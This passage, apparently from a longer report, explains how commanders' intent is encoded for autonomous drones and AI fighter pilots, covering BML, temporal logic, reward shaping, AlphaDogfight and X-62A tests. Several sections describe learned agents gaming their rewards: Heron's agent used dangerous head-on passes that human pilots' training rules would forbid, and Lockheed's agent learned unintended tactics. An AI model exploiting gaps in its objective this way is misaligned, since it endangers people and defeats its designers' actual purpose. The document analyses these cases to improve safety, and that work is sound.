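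Consensus prevents this by making the drones exchange bids before they commit. If every drone sends its list separately to every other, four drones need 12 messages a round and forty need 1,560. Broadcasting cuts that to one transmission per drone if all of them are in range. Agreement may take several rounds, which delays departure. The swap completes the surveys six minutes sooner than the greedy plan, so drones that spend seven minutes negotiating it finish a minute later than if they had followed the greedy plan at once.

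Another remedy is to settle in advance which constraints the team must satisfy together. The planning model groups constraints that apply across a whole level of planning into a category called a synchronisation. A drone could then replan freely within its own job and contact the others only when a change would break a shared constraint. This reduces radio traffic during the mission but adds work beforehand. *ADP 6-0* similarly calls for enough checkpoints and phase lines on maps for leaders to use as shared references when they have to depart from the order. With such references, a drone can announce a change of plan in a few characters.

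In case the drones lose radio contact completely, the commander can add a fixed rule that if they have not agreed within a minute, drone 1 takes the ford and drone 2 takes the centre bridge. In the headwind, the drones then finish both surveys 16 minutes after setting off, one minute later than under the best plan.

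## Expressing intent in a formal language

Planning software that assigns drones to crossings needs tasks, deadlines and conditions as data, but commanders write their intent in English. Since about 2001, researchers have tried to solve this problem with formal languages, whose fixed vocabulary and rules leave a computer only one way to parse each sentence. Much of this work was for simulations rather than robots.

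### Orders that a computer can parse

In many military exercises, officers write orders on their usual command system while a simulation moves imaginary troops. American command systems sent messages in a standard format, and simulations could use many of the fields. But the third paragraph of an operations order, which covers how the force will carry out the operation and includes the commander's intent, was free text. So operators had to read each order and enter it into the simulation by hand, which took a lot of staff.

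Battle Management Language (BML) was an attempt to make this step unnecessary. In *An Operational Decision Support Model using BML* (2009), Per Gustavsson of the Swedish defence company Saab described it as a single unambiguous language intended for command systems, simulations and robots.

Battle Management Language (BML) describes a task by who does what, where, when and why. In one of Gustavsson's examples, a cavalry squadron (who) screens (what) the zone between two lines on the map (where), on order (when), to protect the division's left flank (why). The "why" field lets a machine store a task's purpose, but the entry may not express much of one. In the same example, the "why" for an armoured brigade is to seize an objective, which is closer to a second task than to a reason.

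The five fields can also be ambiguous. *Conceptual Requirements for Command and Control Languages* (Tolk, Blais and colleagues, 2009) points out that "where" might mean the unit's location or the place where it has to act. A computer needs a rule for telling which is meant.

Hieb and Schade (2007), in *Formalizing command intent through development of a command and control grammar*, argued that armies could not solve this with a shared data model, which is an agreed list of things and their attributes. They proposed a grammar based on Lexical Functional Grammar, a theory that linguists developed for human languages. A grammar specifies which parts an order must have and how they fit together. In roughly this style, the original river-crossing order might be:

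> observe | Column-HQ | Drone-Team | North-Bridge | at Grid-X12-Y40 | start 04:00 | end 06:00 | in-order-to enable Column-Crossing | label T1

The verb comes first, followed by who gives the order, who carries it out and what they observe. The label lets other orders refer to this one. The commander's intent is a separate set of statements covering the purpose, key tasks and end state. Here the end state might be:

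> [End State] status-report | Relief-Column | at Far-Bank | 06:00 | label ES1

Software can now find the purpose without interpreting English. But it can't act on "enable Column-Crossing" unless programmers have given it a way to work out what enables a crossing. Without that, the drones would keep observing the north bridge even after it collapsed.

Tolk and colleagues describe a similar problem with tasks. A unit with its own planners can receive a task as a single term and decide how to carry it out, in the tradition of *Auftragstaktik*. A robot that cannot plan may need the same task broken down into steps it can execute directly. Two computers can also use the same term with different criteria for when it applies. One system might measure success in a breakthrough battle by the forces left in the objective area, and another by the ratio of combat power at the end. Tolk and colleagues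 therefore want the language to include the formula for success as well as the term.

### What gets lost in the encoding

Gustavsson's slides include an attempt to encode an end state. The English version requires Skavsta airport in Sweden to be operational and usable by friendly aircraft, and that direct fire, anti-aircraft missiles or mortars "can not affect the airport". The formal version has one line for the airport's status, one for the aircraft, and one stating that no mortar fire is reported at the airport from a certain time onwards.

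The third line is much weaker than the English. It would hold even if an enemy mortar team were waiting for the first transport plane to land, or had fired without anyone reporting it. Gustavsson presumably wrote it this way because a computer can search a list of reports but can't easily establish what an enemy is able to do, which is what the commander cares about. The example also doesn't encode the purpose or the key tasks.

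### From actions to effects to an end state

The Operations Intent and Effects Model was meant to connect the parts of an order. A decision-maker starts from the current situation and forms an intent, which includes a desired end state. Actions cause effects, which produce the end state, and the order describes the actions, the effects or both. Software can work backwards from the end state to look for actions that would bring it about.

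To keep mortars from firing on the airport, for example, a force could destroy, disrupt or divert the enemy company that has them. Gustavsson gives each option a likelihood of suppressing the mortar fire:

| Action against the enemy company | By a mechanised infantry company | By two Gripen fighter jets |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy | 60% | 90% |
| Disrupt | 60% | 20% |
| Divert | 40% | 10% |

Based on these figures alone, a planner would send the jets to destroy the company. Gustavsson also includes a category called "expressives", which describes the commander's style, including attitudes to risk, force, diplomacy and ethics. If this commander prefers little violence and the planner therefore rules out "destroy", the best remaining option is for the infantry to disrupt the company. The table shows, before anyone acts, that this preference lowers the likelihood by 30 percentage points.

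This improves on a bare list of tasks because the software has a record of the intended effect and can choose another way to achieve it if the jets cannot fly. In the river example, the equivalent effect would be that the column knows which crossing it can use, and inspecting any of the three crossings could contribute to it.

However, the model depends on somebody listing the actions and estimating the likelihoods in the table, and Gustavsson's figures are illustrations rather than measurements. An unlisted action is unavailable, as in a hierarchical task network. The likelihoods could also change during the mission. "Use of force: low" translates fairly easily into a rule about which verbs to avoid, but it is hard to know what a planner should do with "unorthodox behaviour: high".

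*Operations Intent and Effects Model and Formalism* (Gustavsson, Hieb and colleagues, 2009) offered the model as a contribution to the standard for Coalition BML, the multinational version of BML. *The Operations Intent and Effects Model* (Gustavsson and Hieb, 2013) presented it as a method for mixed forces of humans and robots, in which people and software would both need to communicate and interpret a shared intent.

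### The current standard

The Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization (SISO) issued a Coalition BML standard in 2014 and then replaced it with C2SIM (Command and Control Systems – Simulation Systems Interoperation). The Dutch research organisation TNO lists a core standard and an extension for land operations, both numbered 2020, in *c2sim in nutshell*. Developers have also worked on an extension for autonomous systems.

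TNO describes C2SIM as specifying the "what" and not the "how", meaning that it defines the information that systems exchange and leaves the method of transmission and the software to the systems' builders. The wording resembles that of mission command, but C2SIM doesn't give a robot any freedom in carrying out its task.

The U.S. Army's Redstone Test Center tried a draft of C2SIM with the OneSAF simulation in a 2019 coalition exercise. According to *Lessons Learned Implementing the C2SIM Standard*, the interface let soldiers control simulated units from real command devices and reduced the need for operators in between. However, the team had to hardcode many of the inputs that determined unit behavior, so soldiers couldn't set them from the device. More fields in the message format would help. The trial suggests that if the format has no field for part of a commander's intent, a programmer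 will decide that part in advance.

Standards work continued in 2025, when NATO specialists contributed to open simulation standards at SISO's workshop, according to Halldale's *NATO Pushes Forward on Simulation Standards* (2025). But this work involved people who build simulations, and it is little evidence of whether anyone uses a formal language to convey intent to drones in the field.

### "Eventually" and "always"

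Many orders combine something to achieve with something to avoid. Tolk and colleagues give the example of marching from A to B while avoiding C, and note that machines need the avoidance stated explicitly, as a "negative task". Temporal logic, which computer scientists use to check software and robot plans, can express both parts exactly. It adds operators about time to ordinary logic, and two are enough here:

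- "Eventually *p*", written F *p*, is true if *p* holds at one or more moments in the period.
- "Always *p*", written G *p*, is true if *p* holds at every moment in the period.

Each can be defined from the other, since "always *p*" means the same as "not eventually not *p*". Suppose the commander has reserved a block of airspace for another unit. The river-crossing intent then becomes "eventually, by 06:00, the column is across, and always the drones are outside the forbidden zone". With the period for each part in brackets, and 07:00 as the time when the intent lapses, the formula is:

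> F[04:30–06:00] *across* ∧ G[04:30–07:00] *outside*

The symbol ∧ means "and". The north bridge doesn't appear in the formula, so its collapse doesn't change the goal. The planner discards the plan that relied on the bridge and searches for another that makes both parts of the formula true.

The planner needs a model of how the drones' actions affect the column, because the drones can't drive the lorries. Suppose the column can get across by 06:00 if it hears about a usable crossing by 05:20. The planner can then work backwards to a report by 05:20 and inspections before that. A plan that keeps all four drones at the centre bridge works only if that bridge is open. Since either crossing could be the open one, the planner should look for a plan that works in both cases, such as inspecting both crossings.

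The "always" part rules out some routes. Drone 1 normally needs 8 minutes to reach and inspect the ford, and drone 2 needs 9 for the centre bridge, which made this the quickest allocation. If the forbidden zone blocks drone 1's direct route and the detour adds 8 minutes, finishing both surveys takes 16 minutes. Swapping the two drones' targets would now take 15, so a planner that must also minimise time would swap them.

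The formula alone would not make it switch. A plan that gets the report to the column at 04:50 satisfies the formula, and so does one in which the drones first circle for 20 minutes and the report arrives at 05:10. A commander would prefer the earlier report because it leaves more time if something else goes wrong. Engineers can add a penalty for delay, or use a version of temporal logic that scores the margin by which a plan meets each condition.

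Software can also use the formula to monitor the mission. It can detect a breach of the "always" part as soon as a drone enters the zone. The "eventually" part isn't settled until the column is across or the deadline passes, but if the column has heard nothing by 05:20, the drones can already conclude from the model that it will probably miss the deadline.

Temporal logic can also express more complicated relations. Tolk and colleagues recommend computer scientist James Allen's set of relations between events, such as one event ending before another starts or taking place during it. At the river, the inspection should come before the report, and the column should cross during the watch on whichever route it uses. George Mason University's project *Intent-based Networking for Distributed Command and Control (IBODC2)* combines Allen's relations with first-order logic to process commander's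 intent. It aims to find several ways of achieving an intent with whatever systems are available.

### What the formula leaves out

At 05:50, with the column still far from any crossing, no plan can make the formula true. A plan that gets the column across at 06:05 therefore counts as no better than one in which the drones fly home. The improved intent for the river crossing avoided this problem by having the drones keep helping until 07:00, but the formula omits that provision because it makes the deadline a condition of success.

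The logic also doesn't rank requirements by importance. If the only way to warn the column in time is to cross the forbidden zone for ten seconds, the planner will report that no acceptable plan exists. This is correct if the zone is full of artillery shells, but if the commander drew it as a precaution, an officer might reasonably want the drone to cross. The logic treats the two cases alike unless someone has encoded the difference.

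The formula also omits the reason for the crossing, so the planner will keep trying to get the column across even if the troops it was meant to reach have already withdrawn. "Across" needs a definition too, since the lead vehicle might reach the far bank an hour before the last one.

Designers can repair many of these gaps. For example, they could encode the limit on false reports like this:

> G(*report a crossing usable* → *a drone inspected it in the past 20 minutes*)

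The arrow means "only if" here. Each repair is exact and easy to check, a serious advantage over English, but someone has to think of it beforehand. The planner's model has the same weakness, since it has to specify what each action changes and what it leaves alone. This requirement is the source of the frame problem in AI.

Formal logic seems best suited to the hard limits in a commander's intent, because most of these are short and stable, and a breach is usually easy to define. Purposes are much less suitable, because their value lies in covering cases that nobody wrote down.

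### Translating a commander's own words

Few commanders would want to write their intent in temporal logic. In *How a machine can understand the command intent*, Schadd, Sternheim and colleagues (2025) tested whether a tool could work from freely written intent instead. The tool was intended for a planning system that simulates many courses of action in a war game and needs information on which results the commander would prefer. At present, people have to program the intent by hand, which takes valuable time.

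Their tool first analyses the commander's language and grammar to find the relevant information. It then shows the commander what it has found, partly in visual form. Soldiers call this kind of check a back brief. Finally, it turns the intent into a measure of effectiveness, a number that a computer can calculate for each course of action. For the river crossing, a suitable measure might be the number of vehicles on the far bank at 06:00.

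Schadd and colleagues also proposed a way to score how well a machine has understood an intent, and showed their results to platoon commanders from the Dutch 11th Airmobile Brigade. The commanders were pleasantly surprised by the level of understanding and appreciated the feedback.

Their reaction is encouraging evidence for the back brief, which lets a commander correct a mistake before the planner uses it. It is weaker evidence that the tool understands the intent, because a tool could highlight the column, the bridge and the deadline correctly, and please its user, without being able to work out what should happen when the bridge falls. The measure of effectiveness is also harder to check by eye than a map. A commander might approve "vehicles across by 06:00" without noticing that a vehicle arriving at 06:01 would not count.

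Modern language models can translate orders much more flexibly, or act on the English directly, but a back brief is just as useful with them.

### Corbett's preloaded key tasks

In an article for the Modern War Institute, Matthew Corbett proposes that jammed drones fall back on preloaded key tasks. This approach needs much less translation. Operators could also load some of the commander's information requirements, such as the locations of particular enemy systems.

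Corbett thinks the necessary technologies exist but that no single military drone has them all. He cites research showing that software can extract tasks from written intent, though little of it concerns military orders. Researchers have also studied how to find one's position without satellites, but he knows of no work that combines this with recognising targets from the air.

In his reconnaissance case, the drone has a list of enemy systems ranked by importance, and the ground unit uses the drone's reports to arrange artillery fire. Searching preset areas works well if the enemy is where the planners expected. But suppose the launchers at the top of the list left an hour ago, and fresh tracks lead to a wood just outside the last area. A scout who knew that the purpose was to destroy the launchers would probably follow the tracks, but the drone has completed its search and has no task that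 covers the wood.

Even when the drone finds a target, the tasks don't settle whether it should return or keep searching. Suppose there are three areas, each taking ten minutes to search, and the drone finds a medium-priority target in the first. If it returns at once, it may miss something more important, but searching the other two areas first gives the target another 20 minutes to move. The right choice depends on how quickly such targets move and how much the commander wants each one destroyed, and a ranked list alone doesn't contain that information.

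The wording of the key tasks makes a large difference. These are three ways of loading the river-crossing mission:

| What the drones store | What the software needs | What it can do when the north bridge collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the north bridge until 06:00 | A position and a time | Keep watching |
| Find and report a usable crossing from this list | Three positions and a test for "usable" | Inspect the other two |
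| Get the column across by 06:00 | A model of the column and of anything that could help it cross | Inspect the other two, or look for a crossing that isn't on the list |

The first version is the easiest to encode and depends most on the original plan. The second is closer to what the U.S. Army means by a key task. It would handle this collapse well, and a current drone could plausibly carry it out. But if all three listed crossings were unusable and engineers had just opened a ferry upstream, only the third version would give the drones a reason to look for the ferry.

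Corbett argues that specific, close-ended tasks are a good way to limit what an autonomous drone does and keep people involved in decisions about force. The drone in his example finds a target and reports it, but doesn't attack. A drone free to interpret its purpose would be harder to predict, and for an armed drone, predictability could matter more than flexibility. For four unarmed drones at a river, the second version gives up little predictability and would get them away from the wreckage.

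## Turning intent into a reward: AlphaDogfight and Air Combat Evolution

A planner that works from a formal statement needs someone to list the available actions and what each one does. Reinforcement learning needs much less of this, because the machine learns by trial and error which actions score well under its reward function. One of the best-documented military attempts to use it is in air combat. In 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a simulated contest between AI pilots trained by machine learning, and its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme later flew such pilots in a real fighter.

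### Learning from a score

At each step, a learning system receives a description of its situation, chooses an action and gets a number in return. Training adjusts its policy to make the expected total of these numbers as high as possible:

> expected total = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. The discount factor γ is a little below 1, so a reward counts for less the later it arrives.

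For the river crossing, the reward closest to the commander's purpose is one point if every vehicle is across by 06:00 and nothing otherwise. Engineers call this a sparse reward. Untrained drones fly almost at random and would almost never inspect the right crossing and then find the column. Nearly every practice mission would score zero, so the training software couldn't use the scores to distinguish better flights from worse ones.

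Reward shaping adds smaller rewards for behaviour that the designers expect to help. Suppose the team also gets 0.01 points for each minute the north bridge is in view, 0.1 for each other crossing it inspects and 0.3 for a report that reaches the column. When the bridge collapses at 04:30, filming the wreckage for 90 minutes earns 0.9 points, ignoring the discount. Leaving at once to inspect both other crossings and report to the column earns 0.5, plus the full point if the column gets across. If the column cannot cross without the drones' help, leaving scores higher only if it gives the column more than a 40% chance of crossing. The commander never chose that threshold, which follows from the sizes of the bonuses the designers added to speed up training.

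In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a safer kind of shaping. Designers assign a value Φ to every situation and reward the machine for the change from one situation to the next, γΦ(next) − Φ(current). A drone then earns points for approaching the ford and loses them if it turns back, so it gains nothing by flying in circles. They proved that shaping of this form never changes which policy is best. Bonuses for being in a particular position, such as the one for keeping the bridge in view, have no such guarantee.

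### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA wanted to know whether software could learn to dogfight (fight another aircraft at close range). It chose eight teams: Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. According to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), they ranged from major defence contractors to a four-person firm and had less than a year to train their agents.

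The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) ran the contest and built the simulator around JSBSim, an open-source model of how aircraft fly. Each fight put one F-16 against another, and the agents worked the stick, rudder and throttle directly. In the final event, in August 2020, the teams fought APL's own agents on the first day and each other on the second. The best four went into a knockout on the third day. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) reports that Lockheed Martin beat PhysicsAI by 13 kills to 2, Heron beat Aurora 17–2, and Heron won the final against Lockheed 16–4.

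Heron's agent then fought an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's Weapons Instructor Course, who flew using a virtual-reality headset. The agent won all five fights.

APL also trained its own agents for the teams to practise against, and its engineers were wary of reward shaping. DeMay and colleagues describe it as "prone to incentivizing behaviors that are often unintended" and say it limits how good a policy can become, because the developer has already specified part of the solution. The engineers relied instead on self-play, in which an agent fights earlier versions of itself, and on a curriculum that started with an easier task and became harder as the agent began to win. A curriculum can avoid the need for bonuses, but somebody still has to design a series of tasks that leads to the right behaviour.

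### What Lockheed rewarded

Lockheed Martin's team did use shaping, and published its formulas. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, explain that the contest's own score depended only on damage. An agent damaged its opponent by keeping it inside a cone 2 degrees wide in front of the nose, at a distance *d* between 500 and 3,000 feet. The damage per second was:

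> (3000 − *d*) / 2500

This gives 1 at 500 feet, 0.42 at 1,950 feet and 0 at 3,000 feet. The fights involved no ammunition, and the agent only had to hold its aim. An aircraft lost if it ran out of health or flew below 1,000 feet. If neither had lost after 300 seconds, the fight ended in a draw.

This reward is very sparse. An aircraft at the right distance but pointing in a random direction would have its opponent inside the cone about once in 13,000 tries. So Pope and colleagues wrote extra terms for things that pilots consider useful, such as pointing at the opponent, getting behind it and closing the distance from there. They subtracted points for flying too low, for letting the opponent line up a shot, and for coming so close behind the opponent that the agent might overshoot. (As printed, two minus signs cancel in the formula for the opponent's shot, which would reward the agent for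 being a target, but the text clearly describes a penalty.)

Different combinations of these terms produced three policies:

- Control Zone tries to get behind the opponent, into a position where the opponent can do nothing to remove the advantage.
- Aggressive Shooter goes for the shots that do the most damage, which can leave it open to a counter-attack.
- Conservative Shooter tries to keep the opponent in its sights even if the damage is small.

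Ten times a second, a fourth policy, the selector, chose which of the three to use. Each could fight a whole battle by itself, so they differed in style more than in task. The selector won at least as often as the best single policy against every opponent, and much more often against many of them.

The agent finished second in the tournament. It also beat a graduate of the Weapons Instructor Course 5–0, in a separate match from Heron's.

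The engineers revised the reward functions as a former pilot and an Air Force officer watched playbacks of a few fights and judged the behaviour. A second version of Control Zone, for example, added the penalty for getting too close. Heron similarly replayed its agent's flights and held debriefs with a subcontractor to find problems, according to Host in *Heron Systems turns focus to small UAVs after DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials win*.

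Grant similarly learned from Sherman's reply what Sherman had understood. The experts didn't have to state their intent completely, because they could recognise a mistake when they saw one on the screen. But they could correct only what happened in the fights they watched, and each correction was slow. The three lower policies took up to a month to train to their best performance, and the selector up to a week. A commander who changes an intent the evening before an operation can brief a lieutenant in ten minutes, but an agent like Lockheed's would need new training unless its developers had already prepared it for a range of goals.

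The discount factor causes another difficulty for longer missions. Pope and colleagues set it to 0.99 per step. The lower policies took 50 steps a second, so a reward ten seconds away counted for less than 1% of an immediate one. For the selector, which took ten steps a second, it counted for about 37%. That may be enough in a dogfight, but if the drone at the river used the selector's settings, a successful crossing 90 minutes away would count for almost nothing. Engineers can avoid this by having the drone choose tasks less often. With one decision a minute, the crossing would count for about 40%.

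### How a missing term became a tactic

Control Zone and the two shooter policies all had a term for position. The term for Control Zone depended on two angles: how far the agent's nose pointed away from the opponent, and how far the agent was from the line behind the opponent's tail. The term for the shooters left out the second angle. Putting three positions into the formulas gives these values, rounded to whole numbers:

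| Position | Control Zone | Shooter policies |
|---|---|---|
| Behind the opponent, pointing at it | +1 | 0 |
| Nose to nose | −1 | 0 |
| In front, with the opponent behind | −1 | −1 |

Control Zone lost as many points for meeting the opponent nose to nose as for having the opponent on its tail, so it learned to manoeuvre behind the opponent. The shooters scored as well nose to nose as they did behind the opponent. They still lost points if the opponent lined up a shot, but until then they had no reason to prefer attacking from behind, so they learned to attack from every side, including head on. Against the human pilot, the combined agent took aggressive shots from the front and the side.

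Pope and colleagues understood this and kept the shooters as useful specialists. But a reader of the reward function could easily miss it, because the formula doesn't mention head-on attacks. The tactic arose because the formula had no term for preferring attacks from behind. An officer who left out that preference would be relying on pilots to know it already, but a system that starts training with no knowledge of air combat can't fill in what was left out.

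### How a rule became a price

The 1,000-foot floor is the kind of limit that an order would state absolutely: never fly below it. In the selector's reward, the limit became a number of points, to be added to the others. The term for an altitude of *h* feet was:

> −4 × [1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−(*h* − 1300)/20))]

It costs almost nothing at 1,500 feet, 2 points at 1,300 and very nearly 4 at 1,100.

Suppose the agent is at 1,100 feet and has its opponent in its sights at a range of 1,950 feet. The selector's term for a shot is close to its maximum of +5, and the altitude term is close to −4. Another term subtracts up to 1 point depending on how far the nose points away from the opponent, but here it subtracts less than 0.01. If the opponent has no shot of its own, the total is about +1.

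At 2,000 feet with the opponent 90 degrees off the nose, the total would be −0.5, so the low shot earns about 1.5 points more at that moment than safe flight without a shot. This difference results from the values 5 and 4, which the designers chose without deciding that a shot justified flying 100 feet above the floor. Raising the 4 to a 6 would reverse the result here, though it might also keep the agent from following an opponent downwards.

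The two levels of the agent weighed a shot against the altitude penalty differently. In training, all three lower policies got only about 3 points for the same shot, so for them the penalty outweighed it. Military doctrine tries to prevent this kind of mismatch by nesting each unit's intent in the intent above it. Lockheed's team partly anticipated the problem. Although the lower policies had already learned to avoid the floor, the team gave the selector its own altitude term in case it learned to switch between them in a risky way.

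An agent that dropped below 1,000 feet still lost the match, however many points it had collected. But the selector's reward contained no separate penalty for defeat, so hitting the floor reduced the agent's reward mainly by ending its chance to score more. The altitude term was also almost the same at 1,100 feet as at 1,001, so it gave little further warning as the agent descended.

The altitude term worked well enough in practice. Pope and colleagues tested the agent they later entered in the final in 300 fights against three opponents. It won 191, lost 57 and never lost by flying too low. A later version, whose selector was rewarded only for shots and not for aim or altitude, lost three of its 300 fights by flying too low. So did one of two other later versions that had the aim and altitude terms, so the altitude term's effect on crashes is hard to judge. The shots-only version did worse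 overall, with 91 more wins than losses, against 119 and 126 for the other two. Starting positions in training also differed among these versions, so the comparison only suggests that the aim and altitude terms helped.

### Why Lockheed lost the final

In the final, Lockheed's agent took 7% more shots than Heron's, but its shots did less damage because it fired from further away. It often lost in the opening nose-to-nose exchange, when Heron's agent had only a little health left. Within about 800 feet, it seemed to stop attacking and look for a better position for the next pass, while Heron's agent kept attacking.

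Pope and colleagues suspect that a change they made for training hurt the agent in the contest. Training fights often ended almost as soon as one aircraft had a shot, which gave the shooter policies little experience of shooting, so the team multiplied both aircraft's health by ten. The longer fights made it worthwhile to hold a good position for the next exchange, but in the contest there was often no next exchange. The agent also received no information about its opponent's health and no reward linked to it. The team concluded that they had "inadvertently trained our agent to allow giving away near victories".

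The formulas suggest another possible cause. The selector's reward for a shot fell from about 5 points at 1,950 feet to 0.09 at 800 feet, although the damage per second more than doubled. The terms for the lower policies also fell over this range. This would have discouraged the agent from pressing an attack at the ranges where the contest's scoring rewarded it most. A coach would have told the pilot to finish off an opponent that was nearly beaten, but the reward had no term for this, perhaps because it seemed too obvious to need one.

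### Would Heron's attacks have broken the rules?

Heron's agent won with the kind of attack that Lockheed's agent broke off. The Center for Public Integrity reported that Heron's agent turned towards its opponent at the start, fired from the front and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. The agent had 213 kills against other computers and 16 losses, according to the same report. Georgia Tech's researchers, who had competed against Heron, said in a GTRI article that such shots are hard to execute and that fighter pilots don't typically use them.

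Human pilots who flew like this in training would almost certainly have broken the rules. According to the Center for Public Integrity, pilots in Air Force and Navy exercises may not normally come within 500 feet of each other or face off directly. Sandboxx's *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight* also reports that pilots at the event said the agent's games of chicken would violate training regulations. Both sources are press accounts rather than the regulations themselves. The Washington Times (2024), describing a DARPA video, reported that the simulator agent had not yet been trained to follow the rules that keep pilots safe.

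The agent therefore broke no rule it had been given. Whether it did what DARPA wanted depends on the purpose. In war, no referee enforces a 500-foot limit, and a head-on attack that wins might be welcome. But the limit also has a practical basis, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly through the debris and wreck the engine. The contest's score counted only damage, so it gave agents no incentive to avoid debris. An agent could therefore score highly in the simulator with a tactic that would lose both aircraft in real combat, which would be an instance of specification gaming.

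### Perfect information and a millionth of a difference

The simulator also made the task easier than real flying. Both agents received the exact position, speed and attitude of both aircraft, without sensor errors. Aviation Today (2020) reported that an Air Force weapons-school graduate who helped present the final described Heron's aim as superhuman, but warned that pilots never have such complete information in combat. DARPA's programme manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, also spoke of a "limited environment". The result shows that an agent can learn excellent close-range flying from a reward, but it is much weaker evidence that an agent can learn to find an enemy or decide whether to fight one.

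Lockheed's team found that their agent was sensitive to tiny numerical differences. The same network, given the same inputs, produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million between models of graphics processor. The team suspected that the processors rounded numbers differently. At 50 decisions a second, the differences built up until the aircraft was in a completely different place, and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The engineers dealt with this by cutting the inputs to six decimal places and the actions to two.

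Most of those fights were presumably close, and an error of that size would hardly matter to a drone deciding which bridge to inspect. But it does matter for testing, because a policy that a developer tests on one processor may behave differently in a particular fight if the armed forces install it on another, even though nobody has changed the reward or the software.

The team trained the agent against thirty opponents and against itself, from varied starting positions. This reduces the risk of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one only in training. But every opponent was a single F-16 in the same simulator.

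### Adding the rules before flight

After the contest, ACE made the simulated fights more complicated. By April 2021 teams were fighting two against one, and the Johns Hopkins APL was adding missiles and "safety considerations" to the simulation. The agents then had to learn to fly a real aircraft without overloading its structure and breaking it. The earlier simulations had no rules against this, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The developers added such rules before the live fights.

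The aircraft was the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School in California uses to test flight software. Trimble reported in *Four AI Agents Tested For First Time On X-62A* that software from four companies flew it in December 2022. Two pilots sat on board and could disengage the software at any time.

DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) quotes a Defense Department summary of the requirements. To protect the aircraft, the agents had to stay within its flight limits and avoid hitting the ground or other aircraft. They also had to meet what the department called ethical requirements, which covered combat training rules, the zones in which a weapon could be used, and avenues of fire clear of anyone who wasn't a target.

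The department said that the team had pioneered ways of training and testing agents to comply, "in advance of formal verification methods". The evidence for compliance came from tests, and nobody had proved that the agents would always obey. The summary lists the rules without the formulas, so outsiders can't tell which rules the developers built into the reward as penalties and which they enforced separately. The difference matters because an agent may break a rule if the reward it gains outweighs the penalty.

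The X-62A made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over that period, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight. The engineers could evidently revise the system much faster than Lockheed had retrained its policies in 2020, though most of those lines may have had little to do with the agents' goals.

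In September 2023 the X-62A fought F-16s flown by humans. The testers began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved to offensive ones and finally to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. That distance is four times the 500-foot minimum for human training. The pilots on board did not have to take over during the dogfights. DARPA also said that the agents had not broken the training rules, according to FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*.

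The officials would not say who won. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, the programme manager, told reporters that the purpose was to show that such agents could be tested safely (Defense One, 2024). Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall had said in December 2023 that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test", but he didn't make clear whether he meant the flights or the simulations. He flew in the aircraft in May 2024.

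The clean safety record is encouraging, because Heron's simulated agent had been most dangerous in nose-to-nose passes. It suggests that a learned pilot can still dogfight after developers add rules. But there were few flights, DARPA and the Air Force are the only sources for the results, and the opponents followed the same training rules. The flights tested whether the agents would keep to limits their designers had specified, so an agent could pass every test without understanding the purpose of the fight.

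### Enforcing a limit outside the reward

Engineers can also remove a limit from the reward and have separate software check each command against it before the command reaches the controls. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues tested such a filter, called Guardrails, on the X-62A (*Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, 2026).

The filter needs a model of the aircraft, a limit and a backup manoeuvre that is known to be safe. For the X-62A the backup was a level 180-degree turn. Many times during a flight, the filter calculates what would happen if the aircraft began the turn now, and finds the smallest margin by which it would stay within its limits. It then mixes the pilot's command with the backup:

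> command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup, where λ = e^(−β × margin)

The constant β determines how early the filter intervenes. When the margin is large, λ is close to zero and the pilot flies normally. When β × margin equals 1, the backup supplies 37% of the command. When the margin is zero, λ is 1 and the backup takes over completely.

Under Lockheed's reward, a good enough shot could make up for a low altitude. Guardrails leaves the value of a shot out of its formula, so no shot can justify flying another hundred feet lower, which is much closer to what a commander means by "never".

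Singletary and colleagues ran 14 test points over five flights in September 2024, with limits on altitude, position and the load on the aircraft. In one test they set a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700, and the pilot tried to fly through both, but the aircraft stayed between them. The researchers report that the filter succeeded at every test point, though in the load test the measured force exceeded the limit by fractions of a *g* because the aircraft took a moment to respond to commands.

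Such overshoots can occur because the proof that the aircraft stays within its limits applies only to a model, which treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind. Operators can allow for this by setting the limit slightly inside the real one.

A human flew the aircraft in all these tests, so they don't show how well the filter restrains a learned controller, which might push against a limit in ways a human wouldn't. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) had already applied a related filter to a controller trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the X-62A, where the filter had to steer the aircraft away from another one in its path.

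A filter would suit the commander's rule that the drones at the river must not fly above 120 metres. The software could check that rule at every moment, and descending would nearly always be a safe backup. But a filter couldn't make the drones look for another crossing, because they could obey the rule while circling the fallen bridge at 100 metres.

### From perfect data to live sensors

In the ACE fights, the agents did not have to find their opponents with the aircraft's own sensors. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists this among the limits of the X-62A, along with the lack of contested environments, uncooperative adversaries and missions other than air-to-air combat. Two successor programmes followed: DARPA's AIR was meant to study several agents fighting together with incomplete and uncertain information, and the Air Force's VENOM was meant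 to put autonomous software on F-16s in their operational configuration.

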